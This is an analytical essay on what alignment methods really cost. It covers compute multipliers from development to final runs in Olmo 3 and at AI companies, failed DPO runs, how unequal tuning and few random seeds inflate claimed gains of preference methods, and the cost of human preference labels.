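A year earlier, members of the same group had published a similar count in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025). They studied previous Olmo models of up to 13 billion parameters, whose development took 813 runs, and put development at about 50 percent of training. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues compare 82.2 percent with that figure and describe a rise of roughly 65 percent.

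The 2025 percentage is the energy used for development (459 megawatt-hours) divided by the energy used for the final runs (913 megawatt-hours), whereas the 2026 percentage is development divided by the total. The rise is much larger when both years use the same denominator.

| Measure | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Development ÷ final runs, by energy | 50% | about 420% |
| Development ÷ total, by energy | 33% | 81% |
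| Development ÷ total, by GPU-hours | 41% | 82% |
| Multiplier, by energy | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Multiplier, by GPU-hours | 1.7 | 5.6 |

Development's share of GPU-hours doubled between the earlier project and Olmo 3. For each GPU-hour in a final run, the earlier project used about 0.7 GPU-hours on development and Olmo 3 used 4.6. The 2026 abstract therefore understates the paper's finding. The body of the paper has the same confusion, describing development in the earlier project as roughly equal to the final runs when it was smaller.

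Some of the rise may come from how the team sorted its runs. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted six unreleased models, trained for internal experiments, as final runs. Counting them as development instead would raise development's share of energy from 33 to 40 percent, which still leaves a wide gap.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each stage requires its own choice of settings and data. That explanation fits mid-training and data mixing, which took 2.4 million GPU-hours of development. Post-training explains little of the rise. Without the three post-training stages, development would still have taken 79 percent of the GPU-hours, because post-training used few GPU-hours compared with the earlier stages. There is also no earlier breakdown of post-training for comparison, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether the multiplier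 for alignment methods is rising.

### Smaller projects that gave a total

Most papers on alignment methods come from groups with much less computing than the Allen Institute. A few small projects in other fields have published totals, and their multipliers are at least as high.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IADR*, present a neural network that simulates how the boundary between two materials moves. In their NeurIPS checklist, they give the time for each training run on a single V100 chip. Their own model took 16 hours, eight specialized networks took 24 in all, three larger rival models took 197, and three other variants took 47, for a total of 284 GPU-hours. The whole project used more than 2,900 GPU-hours, including early design searches, tuning of the rival methods and failed runs.

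The multiplier is thus a little over 10 if the stated cost is 284 hours. It would be over 180 if Zhang and colleagues had reported only the training of their own model, as many papers do. To interpret a multiplier, readers need to know whether the stated cost covers one run of the new method or every run in the results tables. Most of the 284 hours went to training rival methods, which is unnecessary for someone who only wants to use the new network.

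A study of chest radiographs uses methods closer to those of alignment work. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model read the checklist and judged whether a sentence from a radiology report was correct, and the first model earned a reward when that judgment matched the label. RLHF also works by training a language model against another model's verdicts.

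In the radiology study, one training run took 12.7 to 16.9 GPU-hours on A6000 chips. The whole study, including pilots and every evaluation up to late September 2026, used 279.6 GPU-hours on A6000s and about 37 on four other types of chip. The A6000 hours alone equal 17 to 22 training runs.

However, the paper reports much of this work. The main result rests on three runs that differ only in their seed, and Vosoughi and colleagues also report three runs with a modified reward and one with a different base model. If all seven took about as long as the main runs, they account for 89 to 118 hours, and the multiplier falls to between 2.4 and 3.1. Counting the supervised variants and repeated evaluations that the paper also reports would lower it further. So a project can use twenty times as much computing as a single run without its authors hiding anything, if they report many runs.

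These teams chose to disclose their totals, so their multipliers may not be typical. They could be low, because teams with good records are more likely to publish a total and may also use less computing, or high, because teams that track everything count hours that others forget. Less than 4 percent of the computing for the Moshi speech model went into the final models, so its multiplier is above 25. The known cases show that multipliers between 5 and 25 occur in competent projects, but they don't establish an average for papers on alignment methods.

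### What failed runs add

Failed runs deserve a calculation of their own, because an adopter can inherit a recipe and still have runs fail. Suppose that a full run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and that a failure becomes apparent only at the end. The team pays $c$ for the first attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it is back where it began. The expected cost $E$ of one success satisfies

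$$E = c + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{c}{p}$$

If half of all runs fail, it takes two runs on average to get a success. But a team with money for only two runs has a one-in-four chance that both fail, and it would need money for five to be at least 95 percent sure of a success.

Early detection makes failure much cheaper. If failed runs stop on average after a fraction $f$ of their full length, the expected cost becomes

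$$E = c\left(1 + f\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

If half the runs fail and each failed run is stopped a fifth of the way through ($f = 0.2$), a success takes the compute of 1.2 full runs instead of two. Crashes are usually easy to notice, so the failures that waste the most compute are those in which training appears to go well.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), for example, describes three attempts to use DPO to make Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests. Two were on the first generation of the model and one was on the second, and none made the model safe. The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing dataset of harmful content. For the second, the team paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. The third used about 28,400 pairs that other researchers had published, along with a further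 preference dataset.

The second attempt failed, although it looked successful during training. After an initial round of 24 steps had no effect, the team doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps. The model then ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, by a wide margin. But when it wrote its own answers, it refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not seen in training. In a separate check, it complied with all four requests taken from the training set.

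The training score compares two finished answers that the software supplies. In use, the model produces an answer one word at a time, and an answer that starts by complying usually continues to comply. DPO had changed which of two supplied answers the model assigned the higher probability, but not how the model began its own answers. Menezes and colleagues discovered this only by having the trained model generate text. A team that watched the training score would have completed the full run, so $f = 1$ is the right assumption here.

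The formula $c/p$ should not be applied unchanged to Manacá, because it assumes the same chance of success on each attempt, and the team changed the data and, for the third attempt, the model. Even if the attempts had been identical, three failures would be too few to estimate $p$ well. With a success rate of 63 percent, three attempts in a row would all fail one time in twenty. If a method cannot work on a given model, $p$ is zero and further attempts only use more computing.

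The team then switched to supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals, mixed with harmless requests and general data, and needed three rounds to get a satisfactory result. After the first round, the model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also half of the 34 harmless ones. After the third, it refused 94 percent of the harmful requests and 12 percent of the harmless ones. The team then trained six more versions to study how the share of general data affected the results. Across the two generations, the team ran at least 13 rounds of safety training, one of which produced the released model. Menezes and colleagues do not give GPU-hours for these rounds, which varied in length, so the count does not show how many times more compute the team used than the released model's round alone required.

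Reinforcement learning can make a model collapse into a narrow behavior that no longer accomplishes the task. Vosoughi and colleagues saw this when they applied their unchanged recipe to a different base model of similar size. The first model had learned to fill in most of the checklist, but the second ended up listing a single finding, with no detectable gain in accuracy. An earlier version of the reward had failed in a less visible way. It gave no credit for badly formatted checklists, and the model learned to format them properly but hardly changed which findings it marked as present.

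Failed runs use a fairly small share of the computing, according to teams that log them separately. They took 10 percent of the hours spent on training attempts for DynaCell and, with debugging included, almost 14 percent of the computing for Moshi. Failures at those rates would multiply a project's computing by only 1.1 to 1.2, so most of a multiplier like 5.6 or 12.9 must come from runs that finished normally and helped the team choose between options. These logs probably miss failures like Manacá's second DPO attempt, though, since the software would record a run that reached its last step as completed.

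Other teams may repeat such failures because they never hear of them. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences reward methods that beat existing ones, so researchers drop a method that does not, and others use more computing on the same idea. The total computing that the field uses on a failed approach is then the amount for one attempt multiplied by the number of groups that try it. Nobody has counted those groups for alignment methods. Menezes and colleagues published three negative results, which makes it easier for the next team with a small model to test generated answers early.

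### Experiments and final runs at AI companies

The companies that train the most widely used models seldom disclose how they divide their computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the division for OpenAI in 2024 from press reports of documents shown to investors. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and recorded $1 billion for research computing, an expense it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and a total of $5 billion for research and development.

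Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs of the released models would have cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into rental costs. The estimated cost of the final runs was roughly $500 million, a tenth of the total.

GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million if all three assumptions were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. Those extremes are unlikely, but a final-run share of 5 or 15 percent would not be surprising. Even at the highest figure, GPT-4.5 would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

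Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the analysis to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated each final run from the number of operations:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

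Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining because generating text uses chips less efficiently.

| Company | R&D computing | Share in final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
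| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. If the final runs excluded those models, the share would be about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the company's spending on video experiments.

Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3, with 17.8 percent of its GPU-hours in final runs, falls within the range of the three companies. The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental. The Olmo 3 count covers the work behind one family of models, whereas a company's research and development budget also pays for synthetic data, basic research, models it never releases and experiments for future models. None of the company figures separates post-training from pretraining, so they cannot confirm the multiplier of 12.9, the one that matters most for alignment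 methods.

The estimates may also be out of date. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing for 2025 at about $9 billion, nearly double the 2024 figure, but did not re-estimate the share used for final runs. Disclosure by the companies themselves would be more reliable than estimates pieced together from press reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for tracking AI companies, including how they allocate computing, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

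### How much of this an adopter repeats

If adopters can skip most of the original search, companies behind the leaders should put a larger share of their computing into final runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes from the same two companies that learning from others has not removed the need for experiments. But MiniMax and Z.ai also develop their own methods and models, so their budgets exceed what adoption alone would require.

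The individual projects tell us more about which experiments an adopter can skip. A team that follows the Manacá recipe can leave out the DPO attempts, but it would be unwise to copy the proportions of the training data without checking them. When Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general data from 10 to 50 percent, wrongful refusals fell from 32 to 6 percent of harmless requests. They do not know whether the best range would be the same for a model of another size. The radiograph recipe failed on the second base model, so a check alone was not enough. In both projects, the adopter's main risk is that the recipe will not suit the new model, and the original team's experiments cannot rule this out.

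An average final DPO run for Olmo 3 took about 490 GPU-hours. An adopter who tried ten settings at full length would use 4,900 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9,700 at two dollars an hour. That is ten times the computing a paper would report for a single run, but only 7 percent of what the Allen Institute used on DPO in total.

The same approach would cost far more for reinforcement learning. The final run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours, so ten full-length trials would cost about $1.9 million. Ten trials of the 7-billion-parameter version would cost $195,000, roughly as much as one run of the larger model. Most adopters would therefore tune on a smaller model or with shorter runs, and their total cost would depend on whether the settings they found still worked in a full-length run of the larger model.

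## Would a method still look better with equal tuning and more random seeds?

Tuning and repeat runs cost money, but they also affect whether a method looks better than the alternatives. If authors tune their own method thoroughly and the others lightly, or train each model only once, they can report an improvement that disappears when someone else makes the comparison with equal tuning and more seeds. Anyone who adopts the method because of that result spends money on it without getting the improvement.

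### How a larger search raises a score

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice in papers on preference methods such as DPO. Authors try many settings for the new method, report the best result, and compare it with a baseline at one default setting. A new method with no advantage would usually win such a comparison.

Suppose that two methods are identical, and that the scores from randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. A team tries one setting for the old method and $n$ for the new one. The new method's average lead is then

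$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single draw falls below $z$. For 50 trials the integral is about 2.25, so the lead is 4.5 points.

| Trials of the new method | Average lead over one trial of an identical method |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
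| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |

Most of the improvement from tuning comes in the first few trials, so even a modest search for the baseline removes much of the bias from unequal tuning. A team that tried 200 settings for its own method and five for an identical baseline would report an average lead of 3.2 points. If it tried 20 settings for the baseline, the lead would shrink to 1.8 points.

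Real scores are seldom normally distributed. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, gives a way to calculate the expected best score from the results of a search that a team has already run. Let $V$ be the score of a randomly drawn setting. The best of $n$ draws is at most $v$ if all of them are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall below $v$ leaves the probability that the best score is exactly $v$, so

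$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right]$$

The team estimates each probability as the share of its own trials that scored at or below $v$. If four trials scored 60, 62, 64 and 70, the expected best score is 64 for one trial, 66 for two and 68 for four. A reader who can run only two trials should therefore expect 66 instead of 70. The calculation needs no further training, but it assumes that the team drew its settings at random, and it cannot predict results for more trials than the team ran.

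Dodge and colleagues showed that the winner of a comparison can depend on the tuning budget. They ran 50 random tuning trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a neural network on sentence sentiment classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more.

They also estimated how much tuning went into published results. One paper had introduced a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, along with a new model that beat three others on it. The new model needed 20 tuning trials for its expected best score to match the published one, while the simplest baseline needed only two. With larger budgets, all the models scored substantially higher than the published figures, and which one scored best depended on the number of trials. Among 50 randomly chosen papers from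 EMNLP 2018, 74 percent reported at least some of the best settings, but at most 10 percent reported the range of values searched.

### Preference methods under comparable searches

Several teams have compared preference methods while trying to treat them equally. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) searches over settings for eight methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants using published default settings, so no method gets any tuning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO alone and measures how much its settings matter.

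| Study | Models | Settings tried | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | 5 to 24 combinations specific to each method, times shared learning rates and training lengths | about 86,000 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | At least six values of $\beta$, usually with three or four learning rates | about 15,600 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the DPO variants | Published defaults, five seeds each | about 235, including other experiments |
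| Mahadik and colleagues | Five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, three Llama models | Nine shared combinations, plus more for each size | about 11,849 |

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO with two related methods on data about safety and helpfulness. LN-DPO divides the model's log-probabilities by the length of the answer, so that long answers do not dominate. SimPO does the same but drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. At their best settings, the three methods received scores within about 0.05 points of each other from a reward model, with DPO at 1.6. In direct comparisons of the best models, SimPO's answer beat DPO's 51.1 percent of the time and lost 47.5 percent.

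The methods differed more at settings that were good but not the best. When the team compared models at the 75th percentile of each search, DPO won only 44.3 percent of its comparisons with SimPO. Someone who can run only a few trials might therefore do better with SimPO or LN-DPO, even though the choice would hardly matter after a thorough search.

SimPO has two settings of its own, so its tuning grid had 24 combinations, against five for DPO and six for LN-DPO. The larger grid gave SimPO more chances of a high score, so its slight lead in best scores is weak evidence that it is a better method. The typical scores also depend on how many poor settings the team included for each method.

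Papers sometimes search more settings for a baseline than for the new method. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists three values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations for a variant called R-DPO, but only two values for the method it proposes. Its authors argue that a calculation before training can determine the setting, which would substantially reduce tuning for adopters if the calculation also works on other models.

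Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many reported advantages disappear after tuning. In summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2 and 92.6 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the eighth won 87.2 percent. With 500 test posts, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way, so the differences among the top seven are too small to rank them.

One difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise methods. Pairwise methods, such as DPO and SimPO, train only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Pointwise methods separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 percent on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and the four pointwise methods scored 13.5 to 17.3 percent. There are 70 ways to divide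 eight methods into two groups of four, so the pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times ($p = 0.014$).

Unequal tuning cannot explain that gap. The grids for this model contained 7 to 24 combinations for each pairwise method and 24 to 36 for each pointwise method, so the pointwise methods, which did worse, were tuned at least as much. The gap also appeared when the team averaged each method's three best settings, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it. The two groups were much closer with the smaller Llama model.

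The same experiments show that a missing setting can badly hurt a baseline. The original version of ASFT, one of the pointwise methods, has no $\beta$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on the summarization task rose by 43.4 points. A paper that used the original ASFT as a baseline could have reported a large gain for almost any well-tuned method.

In Li's experiments, no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, perhaps partly because of its settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin five times as large as $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for SimPO was between 0.5 and 2 in their main experiments. For the larger Llama model, they fixed the margin at half of $\beta$, as SimPO's inventors recommend. Default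 settings save compute and keep a comparison simple, but they can favor the method whose defaults happen to suit the task.

A method's settings can matter more than whether the method is used. Mahadik and colleagues rated models by Elo, a score calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, here judged by a language model. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO improved on the supervised model by 176 points. The gap between the best and worst DPO settings was about 295 points, and the worst made the model worse than before DPO. A paper could report its results accurately and still make DPO look excellent or harmful by choosing which of these settings to include.

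### How many seeds a comparison needs

Training runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the training examples and any random starting values. If a paper runs each method only once, a reader cannot tell whether a better result came from the method or the seed.

Suppose a team trains each of two methods with $n$ seeds, and that scores vary across seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To count as significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of clearing that bar (80 percent power), the true difference $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

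$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, each method needs about 63 seeds. The table below gives the total cost for both methods, assuming two dollars per GPU-hour and 490 GPU-hours per run, the average for Olmo 3's final DPO runs.

| True difference | Seeds per method | Runs in all | GPU-hours | Cost |
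|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 126 | 61,700 | $123,000 |
| 2 points | 16 | 32 | 15,700 | $31,000 |
| 4 points | 4 | 8 | 3,900 | $7,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. For very small samples, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, because the team must also estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. Where the formula gives four seeds, the team would need one or two more.

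Li writes that five seeds gave the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so the detectable difference works out to about 4 points, or about 5.5 under the stricter threshold Li used to allow for 19 comparisons. ORPO, the best variant, led DPO by 4.1 points and did not meet that threshold. The study therefore rules out very large gains over DPO under default settings, but it would probably not have detected a variant that was two or three points better.

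Li also found a bug that had made many of the seeds meaningless. The training software did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so every run used the same order. Twelve of the 20 methods ended training with an identical loss under all five seeds. After fixing the bug, Li retrained DPO twice at 3 billion parameters, and the two runs scored 16.5 and 12.4 percent. A team with the same bug could report several seeds with almost no variation, and readers would take that as a sign of reliability.

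### How much results vary between seeds

The example's 2-point spread is plausible, but measured spreads range from a fraction of a point to more than 15 points. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained a model with DPO using four seeds and tracked the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. After 1,000 steps, the margins were 152, 348, 785 and 2,219, so the largest was more than 14 times the smallest. With IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin, they stayed between 4.9 and 7.1.

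A large spread in margins does not imply a large spread in performance. In a separate experiment on three other models, Xu and colleagues measured how well the trained models followed checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Across five seeds, DPO's scores had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.8 points, while ORPO's were 1.7, 6.2 and 7.5 points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 10 seeds per method at a standard deviation of 0.8, but almost 900 at 7.5. To know how many seeds it needs, a team therefore has to measure the spread for its own method, model and test.

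*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more across these runs than with any change of data or recipe the researchers tested, though the model wrote its reasoning in Greek and at a similar length every time. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds, but they were enough to keep the team from crediting a recipe with an effect that was within the noise.

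Fine-tuning results already varied with the random seed before current chatbots. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of 12 to 18 across five seeds on three standard language-understanding tasks, which correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points. It also tested a belief among researchers that the seed 42 gives better results than others, and found no evidence for it.

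Some of the variation comes from testing instead of training. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Hochlehnert and colleagues, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each without retraining them. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on small tests. The 2024 AIME mathematics competition, for example, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than 3 points.

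*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates the variance of a measured score into evaluation noise, which comes from limited test data, and training instability, which comes from real differences between the trained models. A team can reduce evaluation noise by adding test questions or sampling more answers to each, which costs little compared with training, but it can average out training instability only with more training runs.

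A confidence interval may cover only one of these sources of variation. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes several variants of DPO, the best of which won 64.7 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 224 prompts. The paper states that these comparisons use a single seed and that the intervals treat the trained models as fixed. The intervals therefore indicate how much the result might change with other prompts, but not how much it might change if the models were retrained.

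### Seeds and safety training

For a safety method, an occasional bad run may matter more than the average. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to make small models less harmful. In this version of DPO, the model being trained wrote new answers throughout training, and another model judged pairs of them. The paper then used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether the models had lost general ability.

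Gemma-2B's general ability fell by 9.6 points on average with a judge built for safety, but the standard deviation across runs was 15.9 points. Oh and colleagues attribute the spread to individual seeds where the model's abilities collapsed. A different judge gave a similar result. Larger or newer models showed much smaller effects.

These figures describe damage to a model's general ability during safety training. Refusals of harmful requests could vary more or less, so a developer would have to measure them separately.

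An average over a few seeds can easily miss a rare collapse. If one seed in five produces a bad model, three runs have a 51 percent chance of all being good, because $0.8^3 = 0.51$. It would take 14 runs to be at least 95 percent sure of seeing the problem at least once. A team adopting the method can protect itself more cheaply by testing every model before release and discarding the bad ones. If the tests can detect the failure, the cost of an unstable method is the money spent on the discarded runs.

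### Tuning on lucky seeds

Tuning and luck interact, because a team that tries 50 settings once each picks the winner partly for its luck. Suppose that differences between settings contribute a variance of $\sigma_s^2$ to the scores and seeds contribute $\sigma_l^2$. If both are normally distributed, the part of the winner's lead that survives a rerun with a new seed is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

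In the earlier example, the best of 50 trials led by 4.5 points. If settings and seeds contribute equally to the variation in scores, a rerun of the winning setting will on average keep 2.25 points of that lead. Someone with the same model and data can get this remaining gain by copying the setting. But the gain comes from tuning, so an equally tuned baseline would match it.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. Their experiments covered simple control problems, small mazes and simulated robots, and included PPO, an algorithm also used to train InstructGPT. They recommend choosing settings on one group of seeds and reporting results on another. Papers seldom list their tuning seeds, so readers usually cannot tell whether these overlapped with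 the seeds used for the reported results.

Testing with fresh seeds takes a few more runs, but better search methods can save more runs than that. Eimer and colleagues found that automatic tuning tools limited to 10 full runs matched or beat the best results from sweeps of 125 runs. The saving may be smaller for language models, which they did not test.

### When one run is enough

Large effects need few seeds, so not every paper needs dozens of runs. For example, CS-RLHF's share of safe answers was 34 percentage points higher than Safe-RLHF's with the ten-answer safeguard. By the formula, one run of each method would be enough to detect that difference if the spread across seeds were no more than about 8 points. However, a single run would not reveal the spread, and a spread like the one for Gemma-2B would require four runs of each method.

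The reply does not apply to most new preference methods, because their claimed gains are much smaller. Xu and colleagues ran five seeds of their own variant and of SimPO on three models, with gains of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points. The largest gain was statistically significant ($p = 0.013$) and the smallest was not ($p = 0.36$). They claim only that the variant is competitive, which fits the evidence.

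A stronger objection is that running more seeds can take too much compute. If each run used as much compute as the final reinforcement learning run for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, comparing two methods with 63 seeds each would take 12.1 million GPU-hours, more than the entire Olmo 3 project. Companies training still larger models cannot be expected to repeat their main runs to settle a difference of one point.

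Some evaluations may not need more random seeds. Eve and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a trained model and evaluating the procedure that produced it. A company that wants to release a particular model can test that model thoroughly, and it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced a worse one. But a paper that recommends a method makes a claim about the procedure, and one successful run is weak evidence for that claim.

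Researchers can repeat the comparison on smaller models, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Li's study of about 240 runs cost roughly $700, so almost anyone could afford to repeat a comparison at that scale. SimPO came last among the DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it beat DPO, 85.8 percent to 83.9. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings could change sharply even between neighboring model sizes. Two judges disagreed about which settings were best for their smallest model, although they largely agreed for the larger ones. Repeated experiments on small models are useful for estimating how much results vary by chance, but they are a poor basis for choosing a method for a much larger model.

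### What an adopter pays

Adopters must either pay for a fair comparison or risk choosing a method that brings no gain. Suppose a company uses DPO and is considering a replacement. Trying ten settings for each method and then training the best setting for each with five new seeds takes 30 runs. At the Olmo 3 average, those runs would use 14,700 GPU-hours and cost about $29,000. If the spread across seeds is 2 points, this test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.5 points.

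The company should include DPO in the new search, even if it thinks DPO is already tuned. Otherwise the comparison is likely to favor DPO, because it has had years of tuning and the new method only an afternoon. Many papers have the opposite bias. Copying the new method's published settings is also risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that good DPO settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, and they recommend tuning for the particular model, data and goal.

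They also found that after 20 to 30 percent of a training run, the ranking of settings already helped predict the final order. If the company stopped all ten trials at 30 percent and finished only the best three, the search would use as much compute as 5.1 full runs instead of ten. The whole comparison would cost about $20,000.

Validation loss, the training objective measured on held-out data, was an unreliable guide to the best settings, though it takes even less computation because it requires no generated answers. On a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 is the worst, choosing by validation loss gave an average result of 0.62 on chat tests. The company therefore has to generate and judge answers for each candidate. It must also decide in advance what it wants to improve, since the best learning rate for chat quality with the 4-billion-parameter model was one-fifth of the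 best rate for knowledge and reasoning tests.

A $20,000 test is not always worth buying. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the new method brings no gain, skipping the test is cheaper unless adopting a method that doesn't help would waste more than $40,000, including engineers' time and any extra cost of running it. A method that changes one line of a loss function may cost less than that to adopt, so the company could try it without the test.

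The calculation is different for methods that need much more computing. Oh and colleagues tested active preference learning, which selects the pairs of answers that should be most informative rather than random pairs. It didn't consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent the collapses in Gemma-2B, so a team whose model is prone to collapse might still want it. For other teams, a few runs with random selection would have shown that the extra computing improved results very little.

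## What do the human judgments behind a method cost?

Preference methods often cost more in human labels than in computing. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the average final DPO run for Olmo 3 cost just under $1,000. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At the lower price, a thousand labels cost about as much as the training run, and most preference datasets are far larger.

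### The parts of a labelling bill

A rough formula for the bill is

$$C = F + R \times \frac{N k p}{1-d}$$

where $N$ is the number of usable items the team wants (usually a prompt with two answers to compare), $k$ is the number of people who judge each item, $p$ is the price per judgment, and $d$ is the share of the data that the team throws away. $R$ is the number of times the team has to collect data, because a changed model may need new labels. $F$ covers writing the instructions and screening and training the annotators, which cost about the same however many labels follow.

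Teams often save money on $k$. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, for cost reasons, although their trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives an idea of what extra judgments buy. On comparisons that several people had labelled, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77 percent of the time. If the researchers were always right and the labellers made mistakes independently, the majority would have reached

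$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 81\%$$

The real gain was smaller, probably because some pairs are hard for everybody. Tripling the bill bought five percentage points.

Good instructions matter as much as extra judgments. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Labellers then picked the best of four texts. They matched the researchers' choice 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the tasks themselves.

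The InstructGPT team put much more work into preparation. They tested candidate labellers on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and writing careful replies, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers on the first two. They trained the people they hired, answered questions in a shared chat room and rewrote the instructions as the project went on. Much of this work took researchers' time, which a labelling company's invoice would not include.

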